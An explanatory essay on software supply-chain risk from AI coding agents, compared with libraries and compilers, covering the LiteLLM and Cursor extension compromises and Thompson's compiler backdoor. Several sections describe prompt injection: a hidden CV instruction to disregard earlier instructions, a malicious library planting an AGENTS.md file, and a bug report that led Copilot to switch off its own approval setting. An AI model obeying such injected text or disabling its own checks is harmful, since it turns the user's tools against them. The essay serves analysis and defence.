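# Are AI coding tools a new kind of security risk, or the risk of libraries and compilers again?

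## Libraries, compilers and AI coding tools: what is being compared

Software supply-chain security deals with the code and tools that developers take from other people. Almost every modern program contains such code, so an attacker who tampers with one popular component can reach everyone who builds with it. An attack that reaches its victims through a component or tool they already trust is called a software supply-chain attack. During the 2020s developers added AI coding assistants to the tools they relied on. These assistants use a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) to suggest or write code, and the more capable ones also choose packages, edit files and run commands. Security practitioners disagree about how much the assistants change the risk. Some think they give the old supply-chain problem a new entry point, while others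 think they introduce a weakness that the old defences cannot remove.

### How a program is put together

Someone who writes an online shop usually uses existing packages to parse dates or encrypt card numbers instead of writing that code herself. Each one is a *dependency*, a library or package by someone else that her program needs to build or run. Dependencies have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, so a project whose author chose a dozen packages can easily end up with several hundred. Developers download packages by name and version from a *package registry*, a public store such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python).

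A JavaScript developer installs packages by typing `npm install`. The npm client reads the project's list of packages, chooses compatible versions, and downloads them. For most of npm's history, it then also ran *install scripts*, which is code in a package that runs automatically on installation. Packages can have legitimate reasons for this, such as compiling C code for the machine they are installed on. But johnbillion pointed out to fellow developers of the WordPress publishing software, in *Implement `ignore-scripts` to harden npm usage*, that one install ran the scripts of every package the project depended on, directly or through other packages, and that the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm partly this way.

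GitHub, which runs npm, called these install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). With version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, the client no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the developer lists the packages that have install scripts, approves the ones she trusts, and saves the resulting allowlist with the project. Version 12 also blocks packages that come directly from a Git repository or a web address unless the developer opts in. The Git rule closes a gap that let a package's own configuration file substitute another program for Git and run code even for people who had switched scripts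 off.

Other clients made similar changes earlier. Robert, a blogger who checked the timestamps in the registry, found that pnpm, a rival client, had disabled dependency scripts in January 2025 and added a 24-hour wait for new releases in April 2026. Neither client's changes affect a library's ordinary code, which runs when the program calls it.

In many languages a compiler then translates the source code into instructions the processor can carry out. The compiler is itself a program that other people wrote, and hardly any developer could check its output line by line. (Some programmers now call the language model another compiler, a comparison that depends on what one thinks makes a compiler trustworthy.)

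All of this usually runs under the developer's own account. An install script, a compiler or a test run can generally read whatever the developer can, including source code, keys to cloud services, and the token used to publish packages. A stolen publishing token is especially useful to an attacker because it lets them spread malicious code through the victim's packages. GitHub is also restricting this. From about January 2027, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish a package directly, and a person will have to approve the release before it becomes public.

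### The usual remedies and what they assume

*Pinning* fixes a dependency to one exact version, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the package changes. A developer who pins a package gets the same files tomorrow as today, even if an attacker takes over the maintainer's account overnight. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious.

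A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software and their versions. In SecurityWeek's *From Open Source to OpenAI*, Nadir Izrael, co-founder of the security company Armis, recommends SBOMs as a way to track each dependency's origin and version. He recalls that after the disclosure of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, companies scrambled for weeks to find out which of their suppliers had built the library into their products.

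A *CVE* is a public identifier for one known vulnerability in one product. When a researcher finds a mistake in a library and the maintainers publish a patched release, the CVE record lists the affected versions. Companies use the record to search their SBOMs for those versions, and developers use it to move their pins to the patched one.

The routine depends on a component with a name, a version that stays the same once chosen, and a flaw that someone can find in the code and remove. Libraries never fully met these conditions. A deliberately malicious package has no mistake to patch, so the registry removes it and its users look for a clean version. Install scripts worked as designed, and GitHub dealt with them by changing a default. So a coding tool is not a new kind of risk merely because some attack on it has no CVE, since the older risks already include such cases and a design change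 sometimes fixed them.

### What a coding agent does in a session

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides AI coding assistants into three generations. From 2020 to 2022, the tools completed the line a programmer was typing. Chat assistants followed, and since 2024 the leading tools have been *coding agents*, which can read files, run commands and change a project over many steps. This matters for security because a bad suggestion from an autocomplete tool does nothing until a person accepts it and runs the code.

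A coding agent has two main parts: a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called the harness. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, while the harness usually runs on the developer's computer, where it reads and writes files and executes commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

1. The harness builds the *context*, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. It includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions, guidance the user has stored, the current folder and, last, the user's request.
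2. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command.
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness appends the command's output to the context and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a final answer. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. The model outputs a command that prints the README, the harness runs it, and the text of the README is added to the context, a few items below the user's request. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new context normally starts with an exact copy of the previous one, so a line from a file that the agent opened early is still in the context many steps later. When the text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute.

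Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for a competing agent, gives a longer example. A user types "fix the failing tests". The agent may then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, open them, edit them and run the tests again. Apart from the user's four words, almost everything in the context came from files and program output, and in a normal project people the user has never met wrote much of that text. Some of it was written specifically to guide the agent. An *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md, is a text file in a project that a coding agent reads as guidance, and a *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that people share to extend what an agent can do.

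Coding agents can take many kinds of action based on what they read. Anthropic states that Claude Code can run any command the user could run from the terminal. Its permission settings determine how often it asks first. In manual mode, the user approves each file edit and shell command. In automatic mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on files and network access. But Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from *MCP servers*, programs that give a model access to tools or data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Those tools have to supply their own safeguards.

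### Prompt injection

Practitioners disagree about *prompt injection*, a weakness that arises because the context mixes text from different people. In a prompt injection, a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a job description. One applicant adds a line of hidden text to his CV, asking the reader to disregard the earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The software passes the recruiter's request and the CV to the model together, and the model may do what the applicant asked. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system, but he knows it will process his CV.

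Attackers can get instructions into a coding agent at step 4 of the loop, where a tool's output joins the context. A README, an error message, a web page or a bug report can contain text addressed to the model. The harness labels what it sends, and Bolin explains that every item in the initial context has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The provider's messages rank above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. But the model follows these roles only because it was trained to, and it can fail to. A database can be designed to keep a query separate from the data in it. David C argues that current models enforce no such security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and he thinks there may never be a complete fix.

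### Old risk, larger risk or new kind

In a 2025 case, OpenAI treated a risk from its coding agent, Codex, as the familiar risk of libraries. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had shown that a malicious library could plant an instruction file for Codex and so steer the agent. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA's team called the assessment fair, since a malicious library can already run code, but they also saw "a new dimension" in the redirected agent. OpenAI's assessment covers one attack that began with a malicious library, and does not address attackers who have no library in the project and can only write text.

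Six government agencies from five countries hold that the old risk has grown. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". The agencies add that the autonomy and complexity of agents can "amplify conventional cyber risks". But they also warn that controls designed for human staff do not always carry over to agents. The programmer and author Martin Fowler takes a similar but less settled position. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* (2025), he writes of a "huge increase in the attack surface", which is a claim about the size of the risk. He also remarks that software engineers have so far enjoyed deterministic machines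 and may now have to work without them, which sounds more like a claim that the risk is of a new kind.

David C argues that prompt injection is a new kind of flaw. He starts from an old idea, the *confused deputy*, which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its operators can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

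David C works for the National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies behind the guidance that treats AI security as part of cyber security in general. The two positions are compatible, because least privilege, monitoring and separation may be the right response to agents even if the underlying flaw is unlike earlier ones. A company deciding whom to put in charge of agent security has little need to settle whether the flaw is new. That question matters more to someone who wants to know whether the next release will fix the problem.

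### What would make the difference one of kind

More attacks, or faster ones, would show that the risk has grown. It is a new kind of risk only if the assumptions behind pinning, SBOMs, CVEs and patches fail in a way that more careful maintenance would not fix. Five questions test this, and a single incident can be old by some of them and new by others.

1. *Does the flaw sit in a replaceable file or in how the model reads text?* If a package is malicious, deleting it removes the cause, though not the damage. If the same sentence would work equally well from a README, a web page or a bug report, then deleting one copy leaves the weakness in place.

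2. *Is the attacker's input code or prose?* Code has a fixed grammar and defined effects, which gives a scanner something to look for. A request in English has no end of paraphrases. David C warns against filters that block known phrases for this reason.

3. *Can a release close the flaw completely?* Sometimes it plainly can. Maloyan and Namiot cite earlier research behind more than 30 CVEs in coding assistants, and describe one in GitHub Copilot. The assistant could edit its own settings file, including the setting that made it ask before acting, so text in a bug report could lead it to switch the question off. In August 2025 Microsoft patched this by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly. That shut one route from a hostile sentence to a dangerous action. The patch, as they describe it, did nothing about the model's tendency to follow the sentence.

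4. *Can the component be pinned and inspected?* A developer can pin the Codex harness and read its source code, which OpenAI publishes. Other parts are harder to hold still. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a session, and that the stand-in for a long conversation contains an encrypted item, which the developer cannot read. OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, counts the poisoning of components that agents load at run time among its main categories of agent risk.

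5. *What can it do on its own, and with whose rights?* Coding agents run with the same system permissions as the user, as Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* warns the college's developers, but so does a library, so the rights alone do not separate the two. A malicious library carries out steps that its author wrote in advance. An agent works out its steps during the session, from whatever is in its context, and can adapt them to a project the attacker has never seen.

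## The LiteLLM compromise of 2026 and the case for generating code instead of importing it

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. Users install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and it often arrives as a dependency of AI agents and MCP servers. The attack would have worked just as well on a package unrelated to AI, such as one for parsing dates. But it led Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whose views on programming many developers follow, to argue that programmers should import fewer libraries and have a language model write simple functions instead.

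### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Trivy's developers keep their code on GitHub, where a project can have *workflows*, scripts that run automatically when something happens in the project. One of Trivy's workflows used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs the workflow with the project's own rights when someone proposes a change, even if that person is a stranger. PyPI tells maintainers to avoid this trigger because it is so difficult to use securely. Someone exploited a configuration error in Trivy's workflow to steal an access token. Akamai reports that a group called TeamPCP used the token three weeks later, on 19 March.

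The group then moved from one developer tool to the next. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through Trivy, npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub account (Aqua makes Trivy), and Checkmarx, another maker of security scanners. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* describes a worm that spread through npm between 20 and 23 March. During those days, the group also registered a web domain containing LiteLLM's name to receive the data it would steal.

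LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy, a scanner, as a safety check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that they had not pinned Trivy, so the build fetched the compromised version. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, stored as variables that any program running there could read. The compromised scanner could therefore take those credentials, even though it didn't need them to scan. Dholakia and Jaff present this as their understanding at the time, which they were working to confirm with Mandiant, Google's forensics team.

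### The two releases

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. FutureSearch, the company that raised the alarm, points out in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that LiteLLM's GitHub repository has no release matching 1.82.8. So a developer who carefully read the public source code would have found nothing wrong with it.

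The second release was more dangerous. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) explained the difference the same day. In 1.82.7, the malicious code sat in one of LiteLLM's own files and did nothing until a program imported it. In 1.82.8, the attackers added a `.pth` file, which Python processes every time it starts, so the code ran with every Python program in that installation, including programs that never used LiteLLM.

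The malicious code collected SSH keys (which give access to other computers), cloud credentials, database passwords, command history and cryptocurrency wallets, then encrypted everything and sent it to the attackers' domain. If it found a token for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, it read all the secrets stored there and tried to install a backdoor on every machine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told anyone who had installed either compromised version to treat all credentials on the machine as stolen.

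FutureSearch noticed the attack only because the attackers made a mistake. An MCP plugin running in Cursor, an AI code editor, had pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malicious `.pth` file started a second Python process, which read the same file on startup and launched another, and so on until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Claude to confirm what had happened. According to Willison, who quotes from the transcript, Claude found the malicious file in a fresh download and suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

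Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes in its notice. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is more plausible because McMahon could still download the package after FutureSearch discovered the compromise, which Integrity360 puts at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in an early tally that Willison shared, but it covered only 46 minutes. These counts don't show how many victims there were, since an automated build can download the same package many times a day.

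PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic and concluded that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned, so they took the newest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious releases. LiteLLM's own Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its dependencies, was unaffected because the company had pinned those dependencies.

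### What the old remedies did

TeamPCP could have carried out every step of this attack without a language model. The group exploited a badly configured workflow, tampered with a scanner, read a token from a shared environment and uploaded ordinary Python code that searched for secrets in known places.

The familiar responses also worked, at least for people who already had them in place. PyPI removed the two compromised releases. GitLab lists both in an advisory, with an identifier and the last clean version, 1.82.6. LiteLLM pinned more of its build tools, began separating the build's steps and replacing long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and published a clean version on 30 March.

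PyPI also recommends a *dependency cooldown*, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days. This would have kept out both compromised versions of LiteLLM. Willison noted on the day of the attack that most major packaging tools had added such a setting between September 2025 and February 2026. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to combine it with a scanner that lets those through. It works only if somebody examines the new release during the wait. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM compromise by installing the package, so if every user waited three days, PyPI would depend more on the outside researchers who scan new uploads.

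Coding agents can increase exposure to this kind of attack without changing how it works. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's automatic mode on the same day, with default rules that let the agent install anything in a project's own list of dependencies. Willison read the rules and pointed out that they would not stop an attack like the one on LiteLLM if the list left versions unpinned. An agent that installs unpinned packages makes the same mistake as a developer who types the install command herself, though the agent may run the command more often.

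### The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Seven months later, attackers tampered with a coding agent's own software. Cursor is built on Microsoft's editor, VS Code, and users add features through *extensions*, packages of code that run inside the editor. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, CNA reported, citing the company's statement. Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected.

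The attackers had put extra JavaScript at the start of the extension's main file. It ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, according to researchers at the security company Phorion, cited in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*. The attack did not depend on anything the model read or wrote. The code added the attackers' key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer, then opened a connection they could use to get back in. It also sent them the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or tokens. Cursor says the remote login would have failed on most Windows and Mac machines because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on the necessary service.

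Early reports disagreed about where the tampered copy was hosted. Phorion said it had found version 2.1.313 on Open VSX, a marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation that many editors use because Microsoft restricts its own store to Microsoft products. Help Net Security later added that Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputed this. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's own account, which says the attacker placed the copies "directly on the cache used to serve the Cursor VS Code extension marketplace". TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's original extension was compromised. Microsoft's findings fit this. According to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Anthropic told Microsoft that nobody had breached its systems, and Microsoft knew of no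 malicious copy in its own store or on npm.

The attackers didn't need Anthropic's publishing account, whereas with LiteLLM they had needed the real project's token. They replaced the file at the last step before it reached the user. Checking the publisher's name didn't help, as Sharma observed, because the listing was genuine. The editor would have detected the substitution if it had checked the file against a hash published by Anthropic before installing it.

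The credential that let them do this had come a long way. Cursor's detailed report of 13 November, which Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) covers, starts at Fireworks AI, a company that runs language models for other firms. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code* sets out the steps:

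1. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it.
2. With this key, the attacker copied files from storage that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. They included records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials opened several of the online tools that Cursor uses internally, where the attacker found more data and more credentials.
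4. The attacker used a stolen internal credential to write to the marketplace's cache.

The second step is the only part of either attack to which AI coding tools themselves contributed. A session record can contain whatever the agent read, so an agent that prints a configuration file copies any password in it into the record. Ordinary server logs have leaked passwords in much the same way for decades. Agent sessions probably worsen the problem because they take in so much of a developer's working folder. The fix is still to remove secrets from records and keep fewer records.

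### Karpathy's argument

After the LiteLLM attack, Karpathy was alarmed by how deep dependency trees go. The newsletter *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* reports his point that a developer who installs one package may be installing a poisoned one several levels down. He suggested using a language model to "yoink" simple functionality into one's own code instead. A second newsletter, *The 'Software Scare'*, calls this an "Anti-Dependency Manifesto", but the proposal it reports is much more modest, because it applies only when the function is simple enough to make this feasible.

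He had been thinking along these lines before the attack. gu-log's *TL;DR* (2026), a commentary from February, discusses how he had extracted the core of a library for training models with fp8, a compact number format. gu-log argues that this worked because the core consisted mostly of matrix operations and conversions between number types, with few ties to other code. The same post warns against trying it on React Router, a library for moving between the pages of a web application, because React Router is too entangled with the framework around it.

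A generated function has no outside maintainer whose account an attacker could take over. It can also avoid transitive dependencies, and it contains only what the program needs. A flaw in it affects one program, whereas the attackers who obtained LiteLLM's token reached thousands of installations in a morning. Having an agent write the function also avoids the risk that the agent will choose a bad package.

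It is less clear that the advice would have helped in the case that prompted it. LiteLLM reached FutureSearch's machine through a plugin, so the plugin's author would have had to follow the advice. FutureSearch also used LiteLLM deliberately, to switch between models from many providers. Developers disagree about whether that job is simple. Some think writing a replacement would take a few hours because most providers copy OpenAI's interface, but others reply that the remaining differences matter.

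LiteLLM's developers could not have replaced Trivy with generated code. A vulnerability scanner is useful because other people keep collecting newly discovered vulnerabilities, and a model can't generate that collection from a description of what the scanner does. Pinning an uncompromised version of Trivy would have protected LiteLLM, just as pinning protected the users of LiteLLM's Docker image. Much of the safety that Karpathy wants comes from not accepting new code automatically, and a developer can have that while keeping the library.

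Generating the function does avoid two problems with pinning. A developer may pin a release that is already malicious. She also can't stay on one release forever, and each update requires her to trust the maintainers again. For a twenty-line function that rarely needs to change, generating the code seems reasonable.

### What the developer gives up with the library

Generated code doesn't receive updates from a library's maintainers, so a hijacked release can't reach it, but neither can a security fix. Suppose a thousand companies each ask a model for a function that unpacks an archive, and 300 of the functions will write outside the intended folder if the archive contains a specially prepared file name. If all thousand companies had used one library, a researcher who found the flaw could report it once, and every company could find its own copy through a single CVE record. A researcher who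 finds the flaw in one generated function can warn only the company that uses it, because the other 299 flawed functions have different names and code, and no inventory connects them.

Some developers prefer to copy an existing library's source code. In *Integrating Dependencies into LLM-Assisted Projects*, Eidhof describes a colleague who pastes a dependency's files into his project and adapts them, often with a model's help. Eidhof compares this to melting the dependency into the codebase, and he stresses that the developer owns the code from then on. Copied code at least has a known origin, so its owner can still look up advisories for the original.

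| How the program gets the function | Who can change it without the developer's doing anything | How she learns of a flaw | How a fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned library | Anyone able to publish a release | From an advisory for that version | With the next installation |
| Pinned library | Nobody outside the project | From an advisory for that version | When she moves the pin |
| Copied source code | Nobody outside the project | From an advisory, if she recorded where the code came from | She applies the original's patch by hand |
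| Generated function | Nobody outside the project | By reviewing and testing it herself | She writes or generates a new version |

Library users don't always get fixes, because maintainers abandon projects and users can leave an old pin in place for years after a fix comes out. A company that generates its own code can also run scanners or another language model over it to look for known kinds of mistake. But it has to find each flaw itself, while users of a library can rely on whoever finds it first. Functions generated separately can also share a flaw. If a model tends to make the same mistake whenever people ask for the same thing, an attacker who knows the mistake has a good idea of what to look for in other companies' code.

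### How often generated code is vulnerable

This matters more if models often write flawed code. In 2021, Pearce, Ahmad, Tan and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete programs in 89 scenarios chosen for their security risks. They reported in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool, several generations behind the coding agents of 2026.

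Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, ran a larger test for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. It gave more than 100 models 80 tasks in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript. Each task was a piece of code with a part missing, which could be filled in either securely or insecurely, and the prompts did not ask for secure code. Veracode's scans found that the models had introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases overall and 72% of cases in Java. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was not noticeably more secure. Veracode has an interest in finding flaws. The test also had no human baseline, so the 45% can't show whether the models did worse than programmers would have.

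Failure rates varied greatly by type of flaw. Models failed 86% of the time on cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a stranger's text and the browser runs it as code, and 88% of the time on log injection, where a stranger's text creates false entries in a log. They did far better at choosing a sound encryption algorithm, which a program can often do by calling the right function. To prevent cross-site scripting, the programmer has to know which data came from outside, and a model given only part of a program may not have that information.

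Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori did include a human baseline in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025). They compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by human developers, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and the human code had more maintainability problems, but the models' code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. This is better evidence for a difference between people and models, but the comparison is with human code in general, while Karpathy's proposal would replace libraries, and a popular library may have years of use and bug reports behind it.

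Zhao, Wang, Zhang and colleagues come closer to that comparison in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). They collected 200 features from open-source projects in which human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability, asked coding agents to build the same features, and tested whether the results worked and were secure. In the best-known result, 61% of the solutions from SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, worked, but only 10.5% both worked and were secure. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the request did not solve the problem.

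Human programmers had got every one of these features wrong the first time, so the 10.5% does not mean that agents are worse than people. Selecting such features makes the test deliberately hard. The result does suggest that an agent writing a feature afresh often repeats mistakes of a kind that the open-source project has already made and fixed. Someone who imports the current version of the library gets the fix, even if she has never heard of the flaw.

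All three later studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the studies' failure rates are a poor guide to what a current agent would produce. The problem may remain, because Veracode found that code did not become more secure as models got better at writing code that works, but this finding also covers only the models available at the time.

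The studies' results also apply to some functions more than others. Karpathy's fp8 code does arithmetic and handles no text from strangers, so the worst of Veracode's results have little bearing on it. Ordinary tests also have a good chance of catching a mistake in such a function. A function that unpacks uploaded files or displays customers' comments can pass every ordinary test and still fail on an input designed to break it. The online shop can therefore sensibly replace a package that formats delivery dates with a generated function. For encrypting card numbers, it is better off with a well-maintained library, pinned and with a cooldown on updates. Models usually pick the right encryption algorithm, but a mistake in using it may not show up until someone exploits it.

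## Thompson's compiler and the claim that a language model is another compiler

A developer who follows Karpathy's advice and generates small functions still needs a compiler to turn them into a running program. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could put a back door into a program whose source code contained none. Some programmers now regard a language model as the next compiler, and expect people to stop reading the code it writes just as they stopped reading machine code. If they are right, Thompson's concern about compilers applies to models too.

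### How Thompson's compiler hides a back door

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) builds his attack from two harmless tricks. One is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of other code and reproduce that too.

The other trick works because programmers wrote the C compiler in C. In C, `\n` stands for a new line, and the compiler's source handles it with a rule that amounts to "for `\n`, output `\n`". The character number for a new line, 10, appears only in the compiled compiler, which passes it on whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Thompson shows how such a number gets in, using `\v`, the vertical tab. The programmer first writes "for `\v`, output 11" and compiles the compiler. The new compiler can handle `\v`, so she changes the rule to "for `\v`, output `\v`" and compiles again. The number 11 is gone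 from the source, but every later compiler will still have it.

Thompson's attack does the same with a back door:

1. He adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix `login` program. When the compiler translates `login`, the result accepts each user's real password and also one password that Thompson knows.
2. He adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source. When the compiler translates a new compiler, it inserts both pieces, using the self-copying trick.
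3. He compiles all this with an honest compiler and installs the result as the official one.
4. He deletes both pieces from the source.

The source code of `login` and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who rebuilds the compiler has to use the installed one, which puts both pieces back into the new one. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen an assembler or a processor's microcode, where a back door would be even harder to find.

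Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force report whose authors he could not name. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) identifies them as Karger and Schell, who examined the Multics operating system in 1974. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. In *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, the back door came to light only because a bug in it made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone noticed the growth and unintentionally removed the back door by rebuilding the compiler from assembly code. Both accounts are second-hand, and in neither did anyone find the back door by reading the source.

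Attackers have since tampered with real programming tools. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, mentions attacks on Delphi in 2009 and on Xcode, Apple's toolkit for building iPhone apps, in 2015. In the Xcode attack, known as XcodeGhost, app developers in China installed copies of Xcode from unofficial download sites, and these copies added malicious code to the developers' apps. As in Thompson's lecture, the developers' source code was clean. But the attack worked without the self-copying step, and a developer could remove the malicious code by installing Apple's version of Xcode and rebuilding the app.

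### Wheeler's double-compiling

Rebuilding can't remove Thompson's back door if every available compiler descends from the corrupted one. David A. Wheeler proposes bringing in a compiler from elsewhere. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops an idea that Henry Spencer had posted briefly in 1998.

Compiling the compiler's source with both compilers and comparing the two files would not help, because two compilers almost never produce the same machine code, even when neither has been tampered with. Wheeler explains his solution with a tiny C program that prints the result of 2+2. Two correct compilers will translate it into different files, but both files will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another program, so two copies of a compiler built from the same source with different compilers should produce identical output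 when given the same input.

Suppose a developer wants to check compiler A, a 900,000-byte file. Its makers published its source, s, and built A by compiling s with an earlier build of the same source. The developer also has T, an old, slow compiler from an unrelated project.

1. She compiles s with T. The result, X, is 1.4 million bytes long because T writes clumsy machine code. X looks nothing like A, but if T is honest, X does what s prescribes.
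2. She compiles s again, this time with X, and gets a file Y.
3. She compares Y with A, byte by byte.

If A doesn't contain Thompson's two pieces, then A and X follow the same rules and Y matches A exactly. If A does contain them, it has, say, 2,000 bytes that Y lacks, because neither T nor s supplied them. Wheeler writes c(s, T) for the result of compiling s with T, so the test is whether c(s, c(s, T)) = A. If a compiler with different source had built A, the developer would use that compiler's source instead of s in step 1.

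T may even contain back doors, as long as none of them affects this one job. It must support everything in the language that s uses. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, or Y could differ from A even without tampering. A match proves only that A corresponds to s, so somebody still has to read s. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a small Lisp compiler with deliberately corrupted code. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and T, and a defender can repeat it with a third compiler that the attacker doesn't know about.

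*Reproducible builds* apply exact comparison to ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source and tools gets an identical file. To make this possible, a project has to keep details such as the time of the build out of the file and record the version of each tool. Wheeler recommends this kind of check before double-compiling, but found that it often failed because many organisations don't record enough to repeat their own builds.

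When a build is reproducible, outsiders can check a published file without trusting the machine that produced it. LiteLLM's malicious version 1.82.8 contained a file missing from the public source, so an independent rebuild could not have matched it. But reproducible builds don't expose Thompson's back door, because everyone who rebuilds `login` with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted `login`. This is why Wheeler's method requires a second compiler.

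### English as the next programming language

The argument that a language model is another compiler rests partly on history. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits heard it repeatedly at a conference for AI developers in New York, and replied in December 2025 in the company's *Can chatbots craft correct code?* People there told him that developers would soon never need to look at code, and pointed out that some assembly programmers had resisted C when it became popular because it gave them less control. On this view, English is the next higher-level language, and the model translates it into Python or C as a compiler translates C into machine code.

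*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a blog post that rejects the comparison, quotes a common short version of it: "You don't review the compiler output, why review the LLM output?" Some programmers already work this way. Mechanical Orchard, a company that modernises old mainframe software, gives the example of Steve Yegge, who says he has never looked at the code of Beads, his 225,000-line program with tens of thousands of users. Another example is Drew Breunig's library `whenwords`, which contains a specification and tests but no code.

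Programmers had versions of this argument long before language models. *Let's talk about LLMs* cites a remark by the computer scientist David Parnas that "automatic programming" had always been a polite name for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. Edsger Dijkstra, another computer scientist, called it foolish to program in ordinary language, which he thought was too imprecise.

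Trail of Bits replies that a compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, while a language model doesn't guarantee this. A compiler may choose which registers to use or rearrange a loop, but if the translated program doesn't do what the source says, the compiler has a bug. Trail of Bits admits a gap here, because cryptographic code often has to take the same time whatever the input, and most languages give the programmer no way to specify that.

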